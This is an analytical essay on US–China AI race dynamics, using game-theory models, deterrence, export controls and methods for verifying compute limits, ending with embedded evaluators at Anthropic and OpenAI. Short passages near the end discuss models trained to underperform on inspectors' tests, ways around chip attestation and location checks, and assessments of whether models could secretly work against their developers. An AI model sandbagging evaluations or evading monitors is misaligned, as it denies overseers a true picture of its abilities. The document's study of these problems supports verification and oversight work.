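Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American rule on publication wouldn't apply to their developers. In late July, after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. By the end of that week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models, including Microsoft and, after a day's hesitation, Google and OpenAI. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a post on the Chinese blog FuneralAI, notes that no ban followed, and that far fewer companies would have defended a closed Chinese model. The companies had their own interests to protect,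 but they also had a good argument. A ban on use would have taken Kimi K3 away from American hospitals and security teams, while foreign attackers would still have had their copies.

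## Why do rivals resist limits that could benefit them all?

One-sided limits often restrain only those who adopt them, as an American ban on Chinese open models would have done, so governments and companies have a reason to wait for others to go first. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* summarizes the usual conclusion that everyone would like to stop, but if one side doesn't build the technology, its rivals will.

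Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test that conclusion. The conclusion holds under some assumptions about the danger and the prize, but not others.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to hold back the most dangerous AI development or to race. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
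|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and so should B. Each ends up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't solve it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

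Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner might lose control of what it builds.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races, but it should hold back if B holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

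*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes it less secure. The model leaves out accidents that would harm both countries, on the ground that defeat is the more immediate danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt. It illustrates this with invented payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. A country with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The dispute is about what the real payoffs are.

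### Which game is it?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either game, in which two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence. A state that races against a pausing rival of equal ability raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and the harm from losing control at C, so a government with C = 4 thinks that losing control would be four times as bad as a safe win would be good.

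For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, the equations give each state these payoffs:

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

The game changes at about C = 1.6 and again at about 8.9. If the winner's advantage were 30% smaller, it would change at about 0.8 and 5.9. So one way to make restraint easier is to make second place more tolerable, for example by promising to share the benefits.

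Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern for two companies. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies can only race. When it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. In between, either can happen.

Both sides have to see the danger. Suppose Washington puts C at 4 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Knowing this, Washington will race too, because it prefers −0.18 to −0.31. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly expect countries to keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows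 the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to the race could create conditions for cooperation.

A large lead also changes the incentives. If one state would win 88% of the time when both made the same choice, then for C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever the follower does, and the follower should race. The leader is likely to win anyway and would rather do so safely, while the follower's best chance of winning is to take risks.

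Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C are rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the new safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not what either government would give up because of it. The 15% risk is also a judgement based on surveys of researchers, and a government that put it at 1% would see a very different game.

### How long can cheating stay hidden?

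Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the players face it repeatedly. Suppose two countries agree to hold back, and each will race forever once it discovers the other has cheated. In each period, a country gets R if both hold back, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other holds back. The discount factor δ measures how much a country values the future. If δ = 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now.

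If discovery takes k periods, a cheater gets T for k periods and P from then on. Holding back is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^k/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The first row below uses the numbers from the prisoner's dilemma above, and each other row changes one of those numbers. R is 3 in every row.

| Case | T | P | δ | Longest time to discovery |
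|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 periods |
| Larger prize | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 periods |
| More frightening race | 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 13 periods |
| Less patient government | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 periods |

A larger prize therefore requires much faster detection. This is a problem for limits on AI, because the people most worried about superintelligence usually also think the prize would be enormous.

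The formula also assumes the injured country can still punish the cheater. If a secret project produced a decisive military advantage within k periods, the threat to start racing afterwards would not deter cheating. Inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded, however patient both governments were.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how that deadline can get shorter. If countries pause AI development but keep building data centres, a cheater has more computing power available each month. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would initially need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, but only 5.7 months two years into the pause. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and watching for cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Cooperation could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but couldn't start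 if monitoring cost twice as much.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible and is a problem for any long pause that doesn't limit hardware. AI Futures Project's Plan A, which describes a five-year pause by the United States and China, would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses or a limit on the growth of computing power.

### More competitors and more information

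The earlier paper *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully n teams behave as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

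Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε gains about ε/µ in its chance of winning, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n. It stops cutting when the two effects balance:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With e = 1, the model gives these risks:

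| What the teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

For the same µ, five teams are more dangerous than two in every row here. An exception arises when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Less enmity always reduces the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 50% to zero.

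A more surprising result is that teams may cut safety more readily when they know how close their rivals are. A team that knows a rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, whereas a team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress can't tell whether the cut would matter. This seems to count against making companies disclose what their models can do.

But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never respond to each other. When companies can watch and react to each other, secrecy does harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, slowing down is harder to sustain when a company can hide a new model until release, because it has more time to build a lead before its rival responds. Their *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that competitors push the technology to a certain threshold even with perfect information, and further when information arrives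 late.

These findings are compatible because knowing who is ahead can encourage risk-taking, while knowing that a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop too. Ideally, an agreement would reveal whether companies have stopped without revealing who is ahead, but inspectors who see enough to confirm that a company has stopped will probably learn how advanced its models are.

### The same problem among companies

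Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, writes in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* that competition with other companies keeps each company from slowing down, and that countries face the same problem. Congress could bind every American developer at once, but no legislature has authority over both the United States and China.

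Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates what a common rule might achieve. In its scenario, three companies race from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Each company keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its speed adds when deciding how fast to go. If they race, they arrive in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that would maximise their joint payoff, they would arrive in 69 months with a 6% chance. That rule is calculated without counting the public's losses, so the companies would want it for their own sake.

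The 18 months and the 75% come from AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the companies would race at that speed. The model therefore isn't evidence that real companies race, but it is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, if the government made every company raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of computing power, the risk would fall only to 54%, because the companies would respond by putting more into capabilities. By this reasoning, the White House accord wouldn't slow the race, because it audits safety but doesn't limit speed. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response.

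Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down on their own. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had done so before and would again. These delays undercut the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race, but they lasted only weeks, and both companies were in the lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a leader may pause while the follower keeps racing. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

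### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. The United States has to build it first only if the first country to have it could overpower every other, including those with nuclear weapons. If that is true, they see three dangers. A rival that understood this might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat the country that built it. And if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end American democracy.

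In one of their own examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and either lose control or dominate the world. A US government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction will therefore build it. The dangers of a race are a good reason to seek an agreement, but a weak reason to hold back without one.

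Katzke and Futerman also concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable. They are hopeful only about controlling superintelligence projects, which they expect to need huge, visible data centres. They acknowledge that much cheaper training would weaken that hope.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. Under "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a state wouldn't try to dominate through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage or destroy its data centres.

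In the prisoner's dilemma above, the possibility of sabotage makes cheating less valuable. If sabotage would reduce a cheater's payoff from 4 to 1, cheating becomes worse than cooperating, on average, once the chance of sabotage exceeds one third. If the payoff without sabotage is 10 instead of 4, the chance has to exceed about 78%.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear retaliation answers an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival succeeds. Officials must therefore judge from outside when a research project has become intolerable. They could strike too late, or mistake a new chatbot for a threat and start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a response by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which sets out changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions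 for deterrence. The paper also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Katzke and Futerman see pre-emptive attack as one of the main dangers of racing. A government might wrongly believe it could keep a cyberattack or a conventional strike limited. MAIM's defenders can answer that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone names it, and that rivals would be safer if they discussed in advance what would provoke it. That's a good argument for talking, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage reliable enough to replace an agreement.

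#### Does regulation cost the lead?

Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country can gain speed by giving up oversight and that this speed will make it safer.

Abiri disputes each step. Leads don't last; the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and a review Abiri cites found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Removing safeguards also makes the same models more useful to a country's enemies.

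If a lead disappears within months, a country gains little by sacrificing safety for it. But the country must also keep moving to stay ahead, and a few months could matter enormously if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Rules also differ in how much they slow companies down. An audit need not slow a company much, and better security protects its lead by making its models harder to steal. A pacing rule, however, is meant to slow companies down. Abiri's case is therefore strong for ordinary safeguards but much weaker for a slowdown that China doesn't join.

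### Terms that bind the other side

Rivals who agree that AI should be safe will still disagree about what to limit, because each possible limit would hurt one of them more than the others.

| Possible limit | Whom it would probably constrain most |
|---|---|
| Freeze frontier models at their present level | China, because the United States would keep its lead |
| Set one ceiling on training computation for everyone | The United States, because its companies have more advanced chips |
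| Forbid publishing the weights of powerful models | China, whose developers publish most of the strongest ones |
| Restrict exports of advanced chips | China |
| Require companies to share advanced models | The United States, whose leading companies sell closed ones |

Most of these have a serious safety or fairness case behind them, and each also has an obvious sponsor. In September, Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. Roytburg observes that OpenAI and Anthropic want extensive testing and a coordinated pace, a regime that a few rich companies could meet most easily. In a response quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese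 state newspaper, called Amodei's pacing essay an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

Even a limit that both sides accept may be ambiguous. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and that AI shouldn't act alone in "major" military actions. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

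#### What the two governments say

Through November 2026, Washington's public position was to talk to China about AI but not slow down. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Yet Bessent had just proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

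Beijing talks about limits much more readily. Xi called in July for better measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. He said at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China's main standards body for AI wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement "demands attention and vigilance". None of these statements includes an offer to slow Chinese development.

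#### Chips as a safety measure and a weapon

The United States limits China's access to advanced chips partly to keep its own lead, which makes the controls hard to present as a safety measure. Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in September, but the US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China also had leverage because its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to end later that month.

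The controls could make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American government that wanted to slow down would therefore have a reason to keep the controls.

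The model leaves out the effect of export controls on trust. Each new restriction supports the view in Beijing that "safety" is a pretext for keeping China behind. Restrictions also encourage China to make its own chips, which Washington would find harder to count and couldn't withhold. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks it is many years behind. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits. It would be wise to do so in stages, since it couldn't recover chips already sold if the deal collapsed.

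### Does Beijing mean it?

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the evidence for optimism. It traces Chinese interest in global AI governance to 2017. At Davos in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. China set up its own AI safety institute the following month. Its leaders include Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who have both warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. They have access to the government, and their selection suggests that Beijing considers the danger real.

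Sceptics can fairly reply that MIRI wants an international agreement and chose quotations that support one. A country can call for restraint without practising it, and a country that is behind gains if its calls persuade the leading country to slow down. China's calls for a framework are mostly general, and when an American executive proposed a specific slowdown, a Chinese state newspaper denounced the proposal. Chinese companies have continued to publish models that, according to Bessent, people are using in cyberattacks.

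But a government that sincerely wanted fair terms might behave much the same way. Any follower would object to a slowdown that preserved the leader's advantage, and Beijing has particular reasons to distrust Amodei. Katzke and Futerman point out that in 2024 he called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese analysts who doubt American good faith can also cite the chip controls and Trump's repeated promises to win.

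Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. According to Reddy, Chinese officials have discussed with the industry whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such a restriction would give up some of the goodwill and influence China has gained by giving models away, although it could also protect Chinese companies' commercial secrets.

Reddy thinks the two countries are unlikely to limit AI's capabilities directly and suggests starting with notification of serious incidents, shared testing methods, and identity checks on people who use the most dangerous models. None of these would slow anyone down much. In a prisoner's dilemma they wouldn't lead to restraint either, because both sides would keep small promises and still race. But they could help in a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other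 would too. If one government discovered that the other had concealed a serious incident after promising to report it, it would have reason to doubt the other's promises before risking much on them.

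## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Governments that doubt each other's promises could let each other's inspectors in, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and that rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less by agreeing to limits. It argues that they rarely agree because an inspector who sees enough to catch cheating usually sees other things as well. Someone checking a base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base.

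An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to make cheating likely to be detected, but not so much that the inspected side would be left much weaker if the agreement collapsed. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions, and then even governments that sincerely want a deal can't reach one.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much detection a deal needs. Suppose a state could work secretly on a banned weapon. Each period of work costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Having the weapon would be worth G more to the state than being caught and punished. The deal saves the two sides S between them, and the other side has a probability τ of noticing work that hasn't yet succeeded. With δ as the discount factor again, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

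δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, S = 2, G = 12 and k = 0.2, τ must be at least 44%. If spies and satellites achieve only 20%, inspectors have to make up the difference. If the secret work goes twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the required τ rises to 112%. Even certain detection once a period would be too late, so inspectors would have to look more often. AI that speeds up its own development would make this problem worse.

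After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it wasn't hiding anything, but feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The limited inspections never reassured other governments, and their doubts contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed weaknesses in its forces, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without them. The great powers did limit battleships, because their spies could check those limits without inspectors. If China or the United States refused to open a data centre to inspectors today, the reason would be as hard to determine as it was with Iraq.

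### Is AI an impossible case?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies that also have civilian uses, looking at how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one and how much else in the armed forces and the economy depends on the technology.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Warships: states rely on spying or on restricted inspections |
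| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and most drones: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

One analysis calls the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI to anyone who can't examine its inner workings. But the same algorithms may run a state's weapons, banks and factories, so no state will want a rival to examine them.

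This verdict concerns military uses of AI, but many proposed guardrails apply regardless of use. A cap on training computation covers an army's model and a hospital's alike, so an inspector has to measure the size of a training run but not determine its purpose. A smaller version of the problem remains, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers, and the inspector has to tell which they are doing.

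Frontier training is also much less widespread than AI in general. Only a few companies do it, in very large data centres, with chips from a handful of factories. The nuclear industry of the 1960s was similarly concentrated. An American official wrote in 1967 that governments could often find nuclear plants on their own, but usually couldn't tell what went on inside without inspection. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But the inspections threatened little beyond the nuclear industry, and the Germans saw that inspections would reassure Moscow and so make an attack less likely.

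In one way, AI is harder to inspect securely than nuclear power, because an inspector could carry away the technology itself. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a portable drive, and an inspector could remember a better training method.

### What inspectors could observe

| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what any chip is doing | Manufacturers have sales records, but there is no international registry |
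| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What it is doing | Nvidia has developed an optional version |
| Satellite searches | Large buildings, cooling equipment and substations | Small or underground sites, and everything indoors | Yes |
| Power monitoring | How much electricity a site uses | What the electricity is for, and private generators | Utilities measure it, but no AI treaty makes countries share the figures |
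| Records of computation | The size of each declared training run | Runs on undeclared chips | Developers keep records, but methods for checking them are experimental |
| Hardware that attests to its workload | Which software a chip is running | Tampering by an owner with physical access | Some chips can attest to their software, but none has a system built for treaties |
| On-site inspections | Equipment, cables and records | Sites the inspectors don't know about | Some domestic regulators can inspect, but no treaty covers AI |
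| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans and hidden projects | Small or frightened teams | Yes, with legal protection in places like California |

Sales records are a reasonable start for a registry, but they soon go out of date when chips change hands. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

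A location check would catch some of this. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. But an owner who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei was still asking Congress in late November to pass a chip security bill.

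Records of computation are the most promising way to check a developer's claims without seeing its secrets. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and gives inspectors a fingerprint of each one, a short number that would change if anyone altered the copy. Inspectors can't learn anything useful about the model from it. Later, they pick some intervals at random, and a sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.99^300).

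This works in theory, but nobody has used it to police a frontier training run. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so inspectors would need a tolerance that a cheater couldn't exploit. The two governments would also have to agree on who builds the sealed computer. Even a perfect check would miss a run that the developer didn't declare.

Attestation has a more immediate weakness. Some of Nvidia's chips can already produce a signed statement about the software they are running, mainly to reassure customers who rent them. In October 2025 academic researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to tap a server's memory and extract the keys its processor used for attestation. With those keys, they could also undermine the statements from Nvidia's chips. A government that wanted to cheat would have far more money and could keep the server as long as it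 liked.

Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to enforce its computing quotas inside the United States, if the penalties were harsh. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in a year. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one report that year is about 86%, but if 50 people know, it is about 10%. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people. Interviews are also much less useful in a country that imprisons anyone who talks.

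### How many chips does a cheater need?

The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = C / (r × t),

where C is the total computation, r is the useful computation per chip per second, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second if it runs at 40% of its theoretical maximum. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The B300, a chip in current use, does about 9 × 10^14 at the same 40%.

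| Chip | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 10^24 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32,000 chips | 320 | 79 |
| B300 | 14,300 chips | 143 | 35 |

With cooling and the rest of the equipment, 14,300 B300s would use roughly 30 megawatts. A site that size needs its own substation and is hard to hide from a satellite. The 143 chips would use about 300 kilowatts, as much as a large supermarket, and would fit in an ordinary building.

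The lower limit also requires a far more accurate registry. Suppose a country owns a million H100s and the registry misses 1% of them. The missing 10,000 chips are less than a third of the number needed to finish a 10^26 run in 90 days, but they could complete 31 runs of 10^24 in the same time. To rule out even one hidden run, inspectors would need a registry that misses no more than about 3% of the chips under the higher limit, or about 0.03% under the lower one.

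In November 2025, the research institute MIRI published a draft treaty that uses the lower limit. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Because small clusters matter under such a limit, countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. A single server with eight B300s exceeds that threshold, so the treaty would affect universities and medium-sized companies as well as the largest ones. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a cheater could reach it in 90 days by linking 20 such groups over the internet, if the connections didn't slow them down much. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model across several continents in 2024, though its run took only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

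Enforcing such a low limit wouldn't require inspectors to catch every breach at first. If real danger starts at 10^26, a cheater who secretly trains a model with 10^24 or even 10^25 has broken the treaty without endangering anyone. Inspectors only have to find the clusters of many thousands of chips, which they probably can. This hundredfold safety margin is a good reason to set the limit low.

The margin shrinks as training methods improve. It disappears in about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, and in two years if efficiency improves tenfold each year. After that, a few hundred hidden H100s could train a dangerous model. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. This makes sense, but the treaty then depends on checking the work of researchers, which is much harder than counting chips.

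### What a chip count can't show

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An inspector who tracked only training computation would have missed the doubling.

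To see the change, METR needed benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, all of which a competitor would want. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off arose here within a single company, even though the inspector was friendly and the company had invited it.

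An inspector who had only interviews might have badly overestimated the acceleration. Employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but the measured pace had only doubled. Both figures could be right, since writing code faster doesn't remove every other delay.

Dangerous capabilities are hard to verify even with this much access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If two organisations that cooperate closely can't settle such a question, American and Chinese officials would find it much harder.

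A company or country could also train a model to do badly on the inspectors' tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could train the model further on the tested skill to see whether hidden ability appears, and have AI systems search the developer's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both methods seem promising, but they require access to the weights and the research records, which are the secrets a rival would most want.

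### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to give outsiders this kind of access. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei, who committed Anthropic to the idea in September, calls it the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly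 defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. A middle tier of evaluators would see more and publish without approval, subject to redactions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposed precaution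 would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies, and a common speed limit would require such comparisons.

#### How good is the comparison with banks?

Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic's research and engineering agents alone number 30,000, or 5,000 per evaluator.

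The difference in legal power matters more than the difference in numbers. A bank can't choose its examiners, refuse them records or end the arrangement, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR has no such authority over Anthropic. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential. So the public learns more about Anthropic than it would about a bank, though nobody is required to act on that information.

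#### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* details the terms of those agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
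| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour after training | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

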